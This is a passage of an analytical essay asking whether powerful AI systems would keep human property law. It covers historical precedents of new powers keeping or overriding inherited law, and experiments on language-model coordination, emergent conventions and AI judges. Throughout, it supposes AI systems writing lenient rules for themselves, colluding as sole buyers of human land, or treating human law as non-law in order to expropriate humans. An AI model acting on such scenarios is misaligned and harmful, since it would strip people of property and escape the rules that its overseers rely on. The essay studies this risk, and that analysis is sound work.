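Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant. Human control over changes to the law would then protect people only as well as the advice did. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that an AI system that helped to write the rules it was subject to would have an opportunity to make them lenient. The statutes might also become so complicated that people couldn't use them without AI help. Courts could still be open and every deed valid, so AI systems would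 have settled on inherited law as claimed, but that law would not protect humans.

Lawful change is a larger gap in the claim than theft, because Grace and Assadi's arguments are mainly about theft. They give AI systems reasons not to rob humans, but much weaker reasons not to outvote or outbid them for land. Assadi told Filan that some people would go on losing property in wars and revolutions, as they do now, but he thought this quite different from humans losing everything. Lawful losses might stay partial too, but only if humans kept some control over taxes on necessities such as land and energy after AI systems owned nearly everything else.

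## What new powers did with the law they found

AI systems able to rewrite the law would face a choice that revolutionaries, conquerors and newly independent states have faced before. These new powers could often have abolished the law they found, but they usually kept most of it. Several, however, applied it only to their own side and took the property of people they had excluded from its protection.

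### Revolutionaries who kept English law

On 3 July 1776, the day before Congress approved the Declaration of Independence, Virginia's revolutionary convention adopted English law while at war with Britain. Its ordinance, reprinted in *Reception Provisions of Virginia and Kentucky*, made English common law binding until the legislature changed it, together with general English statutes from before the colony's founding and the colony's own acts. New Jersey did much the same in 1776, and New York in 1777. Kentucky kept Virginia's general laws when it became a state in 1792. West Virginia broke away during the Civil War, and the West Virginia Legislature's *Common law*, a section of the state code, preserves the common law as Virginia had altered it by June 1863. The Code of Virginia's *The common law* still makes English common law the rule for deciding cases, except where the state has changed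 it.

Five revisers met at Fredericksburg in January 1777 to decide whether Virginia should start again with a complete new code. Jefferson recalled in *Memoir, Correspondence and Miscellanies from the Papers of Thomas Jefferson* that Edmund Pendleton and Thomas Lee were in favour, while he, George Wythe and George Mason were against. The opponents argued that lawyers would dispute every word of a new code until the courts had settled its meaning, which would take "ages" of lawsuits and "render property uncertain" in the meantime. In his own drafts, Jefferson kept the old wording of ancient statutes because judges had already explained it.

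Jefferson wrote this at 77, more than forty years later, and may have made the debate sound neater than it was. But his account fits what the revisers did. They reduced the English and colonial statutes they wanted to keep or alter to 126 bills, which filled 90 printed pages, and changed the substance only where they had a reason to. Jefferson wanted to end the rule that gave a dead man's land to his eldest son. When Pendleton proposed a double share for the eldest instead, Jefferson replied that this would make sense if the eldest could eat twice as much or do twice the work.

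Judges also had reasons to follow English precedent. Wren (2006), in *The Common Law of England in Virginia from 1776 to 1830*, found that precedent gave the state stable rules, which protected existing property, although Virginia's Court of Appeals sometimes departed from it. Katz (1976), in *Thomas Jefferson and the Right to Property*, argued that Jefferson and the revolution's other patrician leaders had no interest in throwing their own holdings into doubt. This supports Assadi's view that AI systems should own property under human law before they become powerful, as Virginia's leaders had owned land under English law.

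Jefferson's worry about lawsuits may matter less to AI systems, because fast ones might argue thousands of test cases before adopting a new code. But all the systems would still have to accept the same answers, including those the answers put at a disadvantage.

New powers could also keep the old law without following its later development. New Jersey in 1799 and Kentucky in 1808 barred lawyers from citing English decisions made after independence. AI systems could likewise keep human law as it stood on a certain date and ignore later human legislation.

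### Conquerors and the rule in Campbell v Hall

Britain took the sugar island of Grenada from France in the Seven Years' War. In July 1764 the king replaced the French duties there with an export duty of 4½ per cent. James Campbell, who had bought a plantation there, sued the collector to recover the duty he had paid. Lord Mansfield's judgment in *Campbell v Hall* (1774), which appears in *Records of Judicial Cases (1763-1820)*, begins with principles that both sides accepted. The laws of a conquered country stay in force until the conqueror alters them, and the terms on which it surrendered are "sacred and inviolable".

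Mansfield thought the new duty reasonable, since the other British Leeward Islands paid it, but he ruled against the king. In October 1763 the king had promised Grenada an elected assembly to attract settlers, who would think their property safer if an assembly made the laws. He had then invited people to buy land there. Having made the promise, he could no longer legislate for the island alone. The case is a good example of a strong party gaining by limiting its own power, because buyers would have stayed away if they had expected the king to change the terms.

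Courts and lawyers repeated the rule about conquered countries for decades. A judge restated it in *Forbes v Cochrane and Cockburn* (1824), as did the American judge Joseph Story in the *General Review* chapter of his *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833). The rule was useful because conquerors were usually few and the conquered already had working arrangements. When Britain took Quebec in the same war as Grenada, it at first promised settlers English law, but most of the roughly 70,000 French-speaking inhabitants went on buying, selling and inheriting under French custom. In 1774 Parliament gave way and restored French law for property and civil disputes.

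Assadi points to similar restraint elsewhere. He told Filan that the Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles because people already accepted them as rulers, which made Mexico easier to run. Some Mongols wanted to clear northern China and turn it into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the khans, persuaded them to leave the farmers in place and tax them.

Yelü Chucai's argument worked because the farmers produced grain and silk every year. Humans who no longer worked would have only land and capital to tax, and AI systems could get the income from them by seizing the land and capital outright. Conquest is therefore good evidence that a new power keeps law it finds useful, but little evidence that it protects owners who have only their property to offer.

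The English rule also had exceptions for people the conqueror did not want as subjects. Mansfield noted that a king who refused a surrender and exterminated the inhabitants would own all their land. In Calvin's Case (1608), quoted by the Maryland State Archives, the judges held that a conquered "heathen" country lost its laws at once. Mansfield called the exception absurd. After his death, *Forbes v Cochrane* still drew another distinction, between conquered countries, which kept their own law, and countries the English had discovered and colonised, where English law applied from the start. If officials decided that a country was settled rather than conquered, they could treat its inhabitants as having had no law to keep.

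### India after independence

India's constitution took effect on 26 January 1950. Article 395 repealed the British statutes that had governed the country, which might have cast doubt on every law made under them. Article 372 therefore kept all existing laws in force until a competent legislature or authority changed them, and Article 13 voided any that conflicted with the new fundamental rights. The Indian Penal Code, which the British had enacted in 1860, lasted until July 2024. The Contract Act of 1872 and the Transfer of Property Act of 1882 are still in force. India's leaders had fought British rule for decades, but many were lawyers, and the country's courts, officials and businesses all worked under these acts.

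India kept most of the law it inherited but took property from some owners. The British had recognised the zamindars, who collected rent from peasants, as the owners of vast estates. In 1950 the state of Bihar passed an act to take their land. It offered owners 20 years' net income in compensation for the smallest estates and only three years' for the largest. When a court struck the act down for treating owners unequally, Parliament amended the constitution in 1951 to put such laws beyond challenge. The princes had given up their states in return for guaranteed yearly payments, which the constitution protected. Parliament abolished the payments in 1971.

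Zamindars and princes resemble Assadi's future humans more than most people in history do, because they lived on inherited rights and others no longer needed them. They lost a great deal within a generation, by lawful means, under a legal order that otherwise survived almost intact. Most of them still remained far richer than their former tenants.

### Russia from 1917 to 1921

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917 and abolished landlords' ownership of land without compensation. They nationalised large-scale industry in June 1918 and many smaller workshops in 1920. They sent armed detachments to take grain from peasants and banned most private trade. But their first decree on the courts let judges apply old laws that the revolution had not repealed and that did not offend revolutionary conscience. They waited until November 1918 to forbid judges to cite the old laws at all.

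Assadi uses these years, known as War Communism, as his main evidence that economies collapse when property rights do. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Soviet statistics collected by the historian Alec Nove roughly match these figures. In 1921 the output of large-scale industry was 79 per cent below its 1913 level, and that of all industry, including small workshops, was 69 per cent below. The grain harvest was about 42 per cent below its 1913 level in 1920 and more than half below it in 1921, when there was a severe drought.

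These figures measure the total fall since 1913, however, so they include the effects of the First World War, the revolution, the civil war and the loss of territory. Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed Russia's national income year by year in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* and found that the economy held up somewhat better during the First World War than historians had thought, and did correspondingly worse during the civil war. This supports Assadi's argument a little, because it places more of the collapse after the Bolsheviks took power.

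It does not show that expropriation was the cause. An earlier abstract by the same economists, *Russia's Real National Income*, linked the worse performance to War Communism, while the published version linked it to the civil war. War Communism and the civil war covered the same years, so annual income figures cannot separate their effects. The Bolsheviks nationalised large industry within weeks of the fighting becoming general. During the war their factories were cut off for long periods from Ukrainian coal and Baku oil, while foreign powers blockaded Russia and the railways broke down. The Bolsheviks were also not alone in requisitioning grain. The tsar's government had imposed compulsory grain quotas in late 1916, and the Bolsheviks' opponents also seized food.

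Assadi has a stronger case on farming than on industry. A peasant who expects soldiers to take any surplus has little reason to grow one, and peasants sowed less land. By early 1921 they were in revolt in several provinces, and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base had mutinied. In March the Bolsheviks replaced requisitioning with a fixed tax and let peasants sell what was left. They soon also legalised small private businesses under the New Economic Policy. By Soviet figures, large-scale industry passed its 1913 level in 1926, although Markevich and Harrison found that the economy as a whole had not fully recovered. But peace returned at about the same time as private trade, so the recovery isolates the effect of property rights no better than the collapse does.

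Most of the damage that can plausibly be blamed on policy came from taking things from people who were producing them. A landlord who lives on rents grows nothing, so taking his land does not reduce what he produces. Between 1947 and 1950, Japan's government, under American occupation, forced landlords to sell more than a third of the country's farmland at prices that inflation had made almost worthless, and resold it to the tenants. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the prices in 1953. The economy then grew rapidly for two decades, and other owners kept their property. The occupation may have made the reform look like a one-off, but the case still counts against any claim that taking the property of people who do not work must ruin an economy. Assadi's argument therefore has to rest on other owners' fear of being next.

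Russia also shows that a new power can bring back old law without returning property to its old owners. Once private trade was legal, traders needed rules about contracts and debts. The Bolsheviks' lawyers wrote a civil code within a few months in 1922, borrowing heavily from German law and from a draft code prepared under the tsars. A note to Article 59 barred former owners, including landlords, from reclaiming property taken from them in the revolution.

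### American slavery

The Virginia convention that kept English law also kept the colony's own acts, including its slave laws. English law alone would not have supported slavery. In Somersett's Case (1772), about a man whose owner meant to ship him out of England for sale, Mansfield held that slavery was "so odious" that only positive law, meaning law expressly made by a state, could support it. Virginia's assembly had made such laws for over a century. Jefferson recalled that the revisers of Virginia's laws only summarised them in a new bill. The revisers had privately agreed on an amendment to free everyone born into slavery after a certain day and later deport them, but judged that the public would not accept it.

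Virginia's laws drew the kind of clear boundary that Grace feared, between two groups of poor workers who had once had a lot in common. A 1705 act ordered parish officers to seize the horses, cattle and hogs of enslaved people and sell them for the benefit of the poor. The same act let white servants keep goods they had acquired lawfully. The historian Edmund Morgan, in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975), argued that measures like these gave poor whites a stake in the system and made them less likely to join black workers in revolt.

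The exclusion of black Americans lasted. Jefferson, who wrote that slaves were certain to be free one day, also thought that nature, habit and opinion had drawn "indelible lines of distinction" between the races. By 1860 Americans held nearly four million people as property, with a market value of roughly $3 billion. In the Dred Scott case (1857), the Supreme Court denied that black Americans could be citizens. It also used a general protection for property to secure the largest exclusion from it, ruling that Congress could not ban slavery from the western territories because a ban would deprive slave owners of their property without due process.

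Owners outside the slave system had little reason to feel that slavery endangered their own land or savings, and slave owners borrowed against the people they held. Slavery ended in a civil war that the slave states began after a party opposed to slavery's expansion won the presidency. The victors freed the slaves and paid most owners nothing. They were more reluctant to take land. In January 1865 General William Sherman set aside a coastal strip for freed families, but within a year President Andrew Johnson returned most of it to the planters who had rebelled.

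### Johnson v M'Intosh and the Cherokees

American courts made settlers' titles safer while weakening those of the people who were there first. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres, most of it still Indian country, to land companies that had bribed its members, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The Supreme Court ruled in *Fletcher v Peck* (1810) that Georgia could not take the land back from innocent people who had since bought it.

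Thirteen years later, in *Johnson v M'Intosh*, the court decided who owned land in Illinois that a group of investors had bought from Indian nations before the revolution. William M'Intosh had a later title from the federal government. Chief Justice John Marshall, who had also written the earlier judgment, ruled for M'Intosh. He held that Indians had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. Marshall knew the usual rule that conquerors leave private property alone, but he thought it could not apply to people he described as savages. His main reason for not reopening the question of whether discovery gave Europeans title was that most Americans' own titles depended on it. The claim might be extravagant, but it "becomes the law of the land, and cannot be questioned".

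Path dependence can work against the original owners of seized property. Security of property usually protects the current holder, and once enough titles derive from a seizure, undoing it would make property less secure.

The ruling also lowered the price of Indian land. Suppose an acre is worth $1 to a tribe and $10 to a settler. If many settlers can bid for it, the price will rise towards $10. If only the government may buy, it can offer little more than $1, and even less if it can threaten war. The legal scholar Eric Kades has argued that this made the rule a cheap means of expropriation. AI systems could do something similar without cancelling any human's deed, by agreeing that only one of them would buy from humans.

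The Cherokees of Georgia and nearby states had taken up much of their white neighbours' way of life. Many farmed with ploughs, some owned plantations and slaves, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution modelled on the US Constitution. Treaties guaranteed their land. Georgia nonetheless extended its own law over them and barred them from testifying in cases against white people. In *Worcester v Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group without authority from the Cherokee government signed away about seven million acres for $5 million, or roughly 70 cents an acre, when the federal government charged at least $1.25 an acre for its own land. Soldiers drove the Cherokees west in 1838. Historians often estimate that about 4,000 of some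 16,000 died.

Assadi replies that the removal was not rational. Jefferson had earlier wanted Indians to take up modern farming so that they would need much less land. Assadi argues that this policy was working with the Cherokees until settlers invaded their land and President Andrew Jackson, out of racism, stopped honouring the treaties. The United States then found it harder to make deals with other tribes and suffered for it in later wars.

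Jefferson's policy offers little comfort, however. Assadi told Filan that the tribes would have kept perhaps a tenth of their land in a "semi-coerced sale". He described this as economically rational but did not claim it was just. By that standard, rational AI systems might leave humans with a tenth of what they own. The claim about later wars is also hard to test. The United States had broken treaties before Jackson, and tribes went on signing new ones until Congress ended the practice in 1871. Soldiers and taxpayers across the country bore the burden of the seizures, while settlers and speculators benefited. A seizure can therefore go ahead even when it leaves the country as a whole worse off.

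### Tasmania

Assadi treats Tasmania as the clearest case of total expropriation making sense for those who carried it out. When British settlement began there in 1803, the island probably had several thousand inhabitants. It had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years, and its people had few tools. Settlers took their hunting grounds to graze sheep, and in the 1820s a war between the two sides killed more than 200 colonists and many more Aboriginal people. Around 200 survivors went to a settlement on Flinders Island, where most of them died. Only 47 were left when the government moved them back in 1847. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, many of them from the families of sealers and Aboriginal women, still live in Tasmania.

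Assadi attributes the outcome to the enormous gap in technology and the fact that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He also claims that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, which is too strong. George Augustus Robinson, whom the colonial government employed to make contact with the remaining bands, travelled among them for years and persuaded most to come in. In 1846 a group on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country freely under an agreement with Robinson and the governor, and had kept their side of it. Historians including Henry Reynolds have taken the petition seriously as evidence of a bargain that the government broke.

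No court could enforce such a bargain. British officials treated the island as a settled colony, under the distinction drawn in *Forbes v Cochrane*, so English law applied and the inhabitants' land rules did not count. Australian courts did not recognise until 1992, in the Mabo case, that Aboriginal title could survive British settlement. The equivalent for AI systems would be to class human law as something less than law. They could then take everything without breaking any rule they recognised.

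### Whether the takers lost their own security

The precedent effect in Assadi's reasoning, under which people who take others' property become less secure themselves, is easiest to see in Russia. Peasants seized the landlords' estates in 1917 and 1918 and had nearly all the farmland by 1920. From 1929 Stalin's government forced them into collective farms, and deported or shot many who resisted. Traders who had gone into business under the New Economic Policy lost their businesses at about the same time.

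A milder version appeared in the United States after 1776, when the revolutionary states confiscated the estates of loyalists, who had sided with Britain. In 1784 Alexander Hamilton, writing as "Phocion", warned New Yorkers that if a legislature could punish whole groups without trial, nobody would be safe from the next faction in power. New York repealed much of its anti-loyalist legislation over the next few years. The federal constitution of 1787 banned legislatures from punishing named people without a trial, and barred states from weakening existing contracts. In this case owners saw the danger and acted before it reached them. In India, by contrast, restrictions on compensation began with landlords and then spread. After the government nationalised the main banks in 1969, Parliament removed the word "compensation" from the constitution's clause on taking property.

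In each of these countries the victims differed from the winners in wealth or politics, and people could move from one group to the other. A farmer could become rich enough to count as a landlord, and a political majority could become a minority. Japan's landlords were also a group that people could join or leave, but the seizures there stopped with them, so seizures do not always spread when people can move between the groups.

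The record is different where race decided whose rights were protected. White settlers in Georgia and Tasmania held their new land securely, and white Americans' property was among the safest in the world while slavery lasted. Abraham Lincoln made Assadi's argument in a private note of the 1850s. He wrote that if a man may enslave another for having darker skin, he may himself be enslaved by the first man he meets with fairer skin, and that if the reason is superior intellect, he may be enslaved by the first person cleverer than he is. Slave owners went on buying slaves even though this logic is sound.

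The danger did spread, but within the groups that were already victims. Between 1887 and 1934 the federal government broke up reservations into private plots and opened the remainder to settlers, and Indian land fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could override its treaties with tribes. Black people who had gained their freedom were also at risk: from 1806 Virginia required newly freed slaves to leave the state within a year or risk being sold again. Similarly, if AI systems took part of what humans owned, the rest would become less secure, whether or not the AI systems' own property did.

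Assadi prefers the example of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for "First they came". Niemöller had supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against people he considered Jews. He turned against the regime when it moved against Christians with Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation, and he later spent years in concentration camps. A racial line that had looked clear to him divided his own church. The mixtures of robot and human that Grace hoped for could blur the line between people and AI systems in the same way. Where that line stayed sharp, the American and Tasmanian cases would be the closer guide.

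### The cases side by side

| Case | Power gap | Shared legal system beforehand | Clear dividing line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American states after 1776 | Small among owners | Yes | No | English law kept; loyalists lost estates |
| Grenada after 1763 | Large | No | No, once the inhabitants were subjects | French law lasted until altered; the king's promise bound him |
| India after 1950 | State much stronger than any owner | Yes | Partial: landlords and princes | Colonial law kept; both groups lost heavily |
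| Russia, 1917–21 | Large once the Bolsheviks had won | Yes | Partial: class | Old law and owners removed; some old legal forms returned |
| Japan, 1947–50 | Large, under occupation | Yes | Partial: landlords | Law kept; landlords lost most of their land |
| American slavery | Very large | Yes, but as property | Yes: race | Property secure for whites; black people excluded |
| Cherokee removal | Large | Partly, through treaties and trade | Yes: race | Nearly all eastern land lost |
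| Tasmania | Extreme | No | Yes: race | Total expropriation |

In these cases, inherited law proved very durable, but the people it protected fared less well. The size of the power gap alone does not explain why some fared worse than others, since Britain could have overridden Grenada's landowners more easily than Georgia could remove the Cherokees. The worst outcomes came where there was a sharp line between the new power and the people already there. Sharing a legal system helped Grenada's planters once they became British subjects, but the Cherokees' treaties and constitution did not prevent their removal.

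Eight cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion than that. Assadi chose some of them to make his argument, and others are here because they are famous and well documented, so their proportions don't show how often new powers behave in each way. The cases are also not independent, because English law links at least five of them and the ideas about race that shaped Virginia also shaped Georgia. Even if slavery, the Cherokees and Tasmania were three random draws, finding no loss of security among the takers in any of them would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true chance of such a loss as high as 63 per cent. That range is too wide to show whether the chance reaches the 5 per cent or so that would protect a small human share.

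The parties were also all human. Racial hatred made some of the seizures worse than self-interest required, while sympathy restrained people and led some of them to campaign and fight for the victims. AI systems might not share either feeling. Conquerors needed farmers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they could not replace a defeated population by copying themselves. Europeans built up their advantage over centuries, which gave their laws and treaties some time to adjust, even if they adjusted badly. No human society has had to decide what to do with owners who made up an entire other species and whose work was worth nothing.

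## Experiments on how language models coordinate and follow rules

The powers in those historical cases were all human, but researchers can also test AI systems directly, so far mostly with small games and mock cases. They usually test language models, which underlie chatbots and most AI agents and learn from huge amounts of human writing. If the claim that AI systems would keep human law is right, different models should find the same options obvious, and people should find those options obvious too.

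### Agreement without communication

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions that economists had earlier put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 questions from each city. Each offered a few options, such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players had to either pick an option, guess what a partner had chosen, or try to choose the same option as a partner, with both scoring only if they matched. The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 with each of three random orders of the options.

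They measured agreement with the coordination index, the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. If *n* players answer, an option chosen by *m* of them contributes *m*(*m* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), and the index is the sum over all options. For example, if ten people choose among five options, and six say Saturday night and four say Friday lunchtime, the index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 0.47. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2.3. On this scale, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on one of five options scores 5.

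The table shows the average normalised index for people and for the largest models in two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The last two columns show results when the model was also instructed to choose as someone from that city would.

| Task | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, told the city | Qwen, told the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
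| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

People who only had to pick an option chose what they liked, and agreed little more than chance would predict. They agreed much more when they had to match someone, as in the flower experiment. The models agreed almost as much when picking as when trying to match. This suggests that the models agreed mostly because they had similar habits, and did little to work out what a partner would do.

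Similar habits help AI systems less when the systems come from different developers. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models beat people at picking, but people clearly beat the models at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. Models from a single family agreed more with one another. Aharon and colleagues write that people beat even single families on those two Nottingham tasks, but in their own averages, Llama beat people on both and Qwen beat them on one. The human advantage on these tasks is therefore modest and depends on which models the researchers combine.

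The models also favoured different answers from people. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000. Many models said 1979, because it is the only prime number. When the options were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as prizes, two people trying to match would have done so 87 per cent of the time, nearly always on money. The models most often chose chocolate, and two of their answers matched 54 per cent of the time.

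OpenAI's GPT-oss models can reason at low, medium or high effort, but more reasoning did not help them coordinate and sometimes made them do worse. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in its list, which fails when each player sees the list in a different order. This is weak evidence against the hope that smarter systems will be better at finding the common option. But the main results come from open models well behind the leading systems of late 2026, and the researchers tested newer models, such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, less fully.

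A sentence or two in the instructions had much more effect. When told to choose as somebody from Nottingham, the models answered the question about days with Saturday night nearly every time, as people did, and two answers then matched about 95 per cent of the time. When told instead to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always picked Ontario from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. It was the only one outside the United States, and people trying to match had mostly chosen Florida. Among the prizes, the models most often chose to win nothing. If instructions can so easily change which option seems obvious to AI systems, whoever writes them could make human law stand out, or some other set of rules.

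Models can also agree with one another on something that people don't expect. Aharon and colleagues compared human answers alone with a mixture of human answers and answers from the larger GPT-oss model. When the aim was to coordinate on the Nottingham questions, the mixture scored 0.87 lower than people alone, who averaged about 2.2. Telling the model to answer as someone from Nottingham reduced the gap to 0.49. Human owners need AI systems to agree with them, so the result for the mixture matters more to them than agreement among the models.

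None of these questions had an answer as conspicuous as the law already in force. Saturday night stands out only by custom, but a land register lists one owner for each plot. The players also couldn't talk, whereas AI systems choosing a law for a contract could propose one. The experiments therefore show that human training data doesn't give models every human expectation, but they don't show that models would overlook existing law.

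Aharon and colleagues also ran a game in which the players' interests conflict, as they do over property. Each of two players has a square on a 9 × 9 board that also holds several numbered discs. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of that value. The obvious solution is to give each disc to whoever is nearer. As in the firewood game, a player does best by claiming everything if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither does. The table gives average totals across the games. The human choices come from earlier experiments with students.

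| First player | Second player | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Program that claims everything | Person | 37.5 | −11.1 |
| GPT-oss model | Person | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| Program that claims everything | Program that claims everything | −20.8 | −20.8 |

The model behaved much like a program that gives each disc to the nearer player. Its human partners did better with it than with one another. It could have earned about 8 points more by claiming every disc. When instructed to maximise its own payoff, the model earned slightly less, and so did its partners. This is mild evidence that models follow an obvious division of goods even when they could do better by ignoring it. But the model may not have worked out that claiming every disc would earn more, and it played only one round, so it had no chance to learn this.

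### Conventions that form in groups

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied repeated interactions in groups of 24 copies of the same model. At each step, they paired two copies at random. Each copy chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. A copy could see only its own last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

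Every group settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds for three of the four models and longer for Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet. Once a group had settled, it normally kept its letter. The argument from path dependence depends on this kind of persistence.

When the only choices were Q and M, the groups settled on M more often, although single copies of each model showed no significant preference at first. The bias appeared as the copies gained experience. In one model, copies that succeeded with a letter kept it over 99 per cent of the time, and copies that failed switched 97 per cent of the time. After two failures, a copy's choice also depended on the order in which it had played the letters. Copies that had played M and then Q, with partners who chose the other letter each time, chose M next 85 per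 cent of the time. Copies that had played Q and then M, and had also failed both times, chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time. A developer that tested single copies of a model for a preference between two legal orders could therefore miss one that would appear in a group.

The researchers then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding copies that always used the other letter. The share needed varied widely between models. In a group of 48 copies of Llama 3, a single such copy (2 per cent) was enough to overturn the weaker letter. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger letter took 16 copies out of 24 (67 per cent). Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even with no added copies. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

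The switching example implies that it should take half the group to overturn an established letter, because every letter had the same payoff. The actual thresholds ranged from far below half to well above it, so payoffs alone are a poor guide to when a group of language models will switch. Part of the reason is that each copy remembered only three to five encounters, so one stubborn partner could look like a trend. AI systems that used courts and land registers would have much more evidence that others still kept the old order. The stubborn copies also kept using their letter regardless of the payoff, so they are a better model of a faulty update or deliberate sabotage than of a coalition hoping to gain.

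Critics objected that nobody can tell such behaviour from data leakage, since the models may have read about this well-known game during training. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they had chosen a standard game to compare models with people and with theory, and that the group biases and tipping points were the important findings. Leakage is hardly an objection to the claim about law, which says that AI systems will copy patterns from human writing. But leakage does limit how far the results reach, because human writing has no record of how powerful machines treat human property owners.

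### Models as judges

To coordinate on human law, AI systems would have to know that it exists and apply it in the same way, even when they might prefer another result.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal based on a war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given the case to 31 US federal judges, in four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. The judges responded much more to sympathy than to precedent. GPT-4o responded much more to precedent, as law students had.

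*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that another AI model drafted and its two authors edited, describes a test in which GPT-4o was asked to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Even when explicitly told to consider sympathy, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared how OpenAI's GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident in which a driver had injured a friend riding as a passenger. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a firm rule or a looser standard. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 followed the law in every case and the judges in 52 per cent. The judges' figure is harsh because the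 study counted any departure from the law as an error, although a loose standard is meant to leave room for discretion.

These results support the expectation that AI systems would keep inherited law as it stands, but they are less reassuring for humans who would depend on it. A judge who ignores sympathy will uphold a valid deed even if everyone dislikes its owner, but will also enforce a land tax against people who cannot pay it, or approve a lawful share issue that ruins them. Human judges sometimes soften such outcomes, and models that behaved like GPT-4o would not.

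Posner offered an explanation in a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He argued that models learn from the "official story" in judicial opinions, which present decisions as following from rules and leave out the motives and institutional pressures behind them. He also doubted that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produce its decisions, so a model's fluent appeals to precedent are weak evidence that precedent decided the case.

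Other research finds models much less consistent. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each phrased 2,000 different ways, and the answers changed with the wording. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion about what a legal text meant, and that models' answers matched ordinary people's readings only weakly to moderately.

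These findings can be compatible with Posner and Saran's because the tasks differ. The judging experiments tested whether the judge would follow the law when it mostly pointed to one answer. Choi's questions, and those in *Not ready for the bench*, are about what unclear words cover. A federal appeals judge asked an AI model a similar question, whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Models may therefore agree about who owns a registered house but disagree about what a vague contract requires.

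Even moderately inconsistent readings of contracts would cause many disputes. Suppose two AI systems each read an unclear clause in the seller's favour 70 per cent of the time, depending on how the question is worded. They will then disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Human parties have the same problem and solve it by accepting a court's reading. AI systems could do the same or choose their own arbiter. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for settling disputes, and AI may spread in private arbitration before it does in the courts. If most AI systems used a single arbiter, its supplier would have great influence over what the inherited law meant in practice.

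A model's role also affects how strictly it follows the law. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models act as jurors with varied profiles in controversial criminal cases, and showed them emotional statements from the defendant. The simulated jurors stuck to their first impressions and often decided by ideology or by affinity with the defendant. Some of this may only be the models playing their assigned profiles. But the same kind of system can evidently act as a strict judge or a partisan juror, so the judges' respect for precedent may come from their role, and models in other roles might not show it.

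None of these models had anything to gain from the verdict. Kolt distinguishes AI systems that produce law, as judges do, from those that must obey it and those that use it to pursue their own business. The claim about property depends on how the last two groups behave, and the best evidence about them comes from simulations in which agents compete for resources or money.

### Simulated societies and markets

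In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai, Zhang, Li and colleagues placed language-model agents in a simple world without laws, where they could farm, trade, give food away or rob one another. Robbery was common at first. Agents who kept losing fights submitted to stronger ones in return for protection, until all of them had accepted one ruler. Robbery then declined and trade grew. The agents may have been imitating Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a famous book which argues that people without a government would submit to a ruler for protection. A single ruler protected the agents' goods, whereas the argument that AI systems would keep human property assumes there will be no such ruler.

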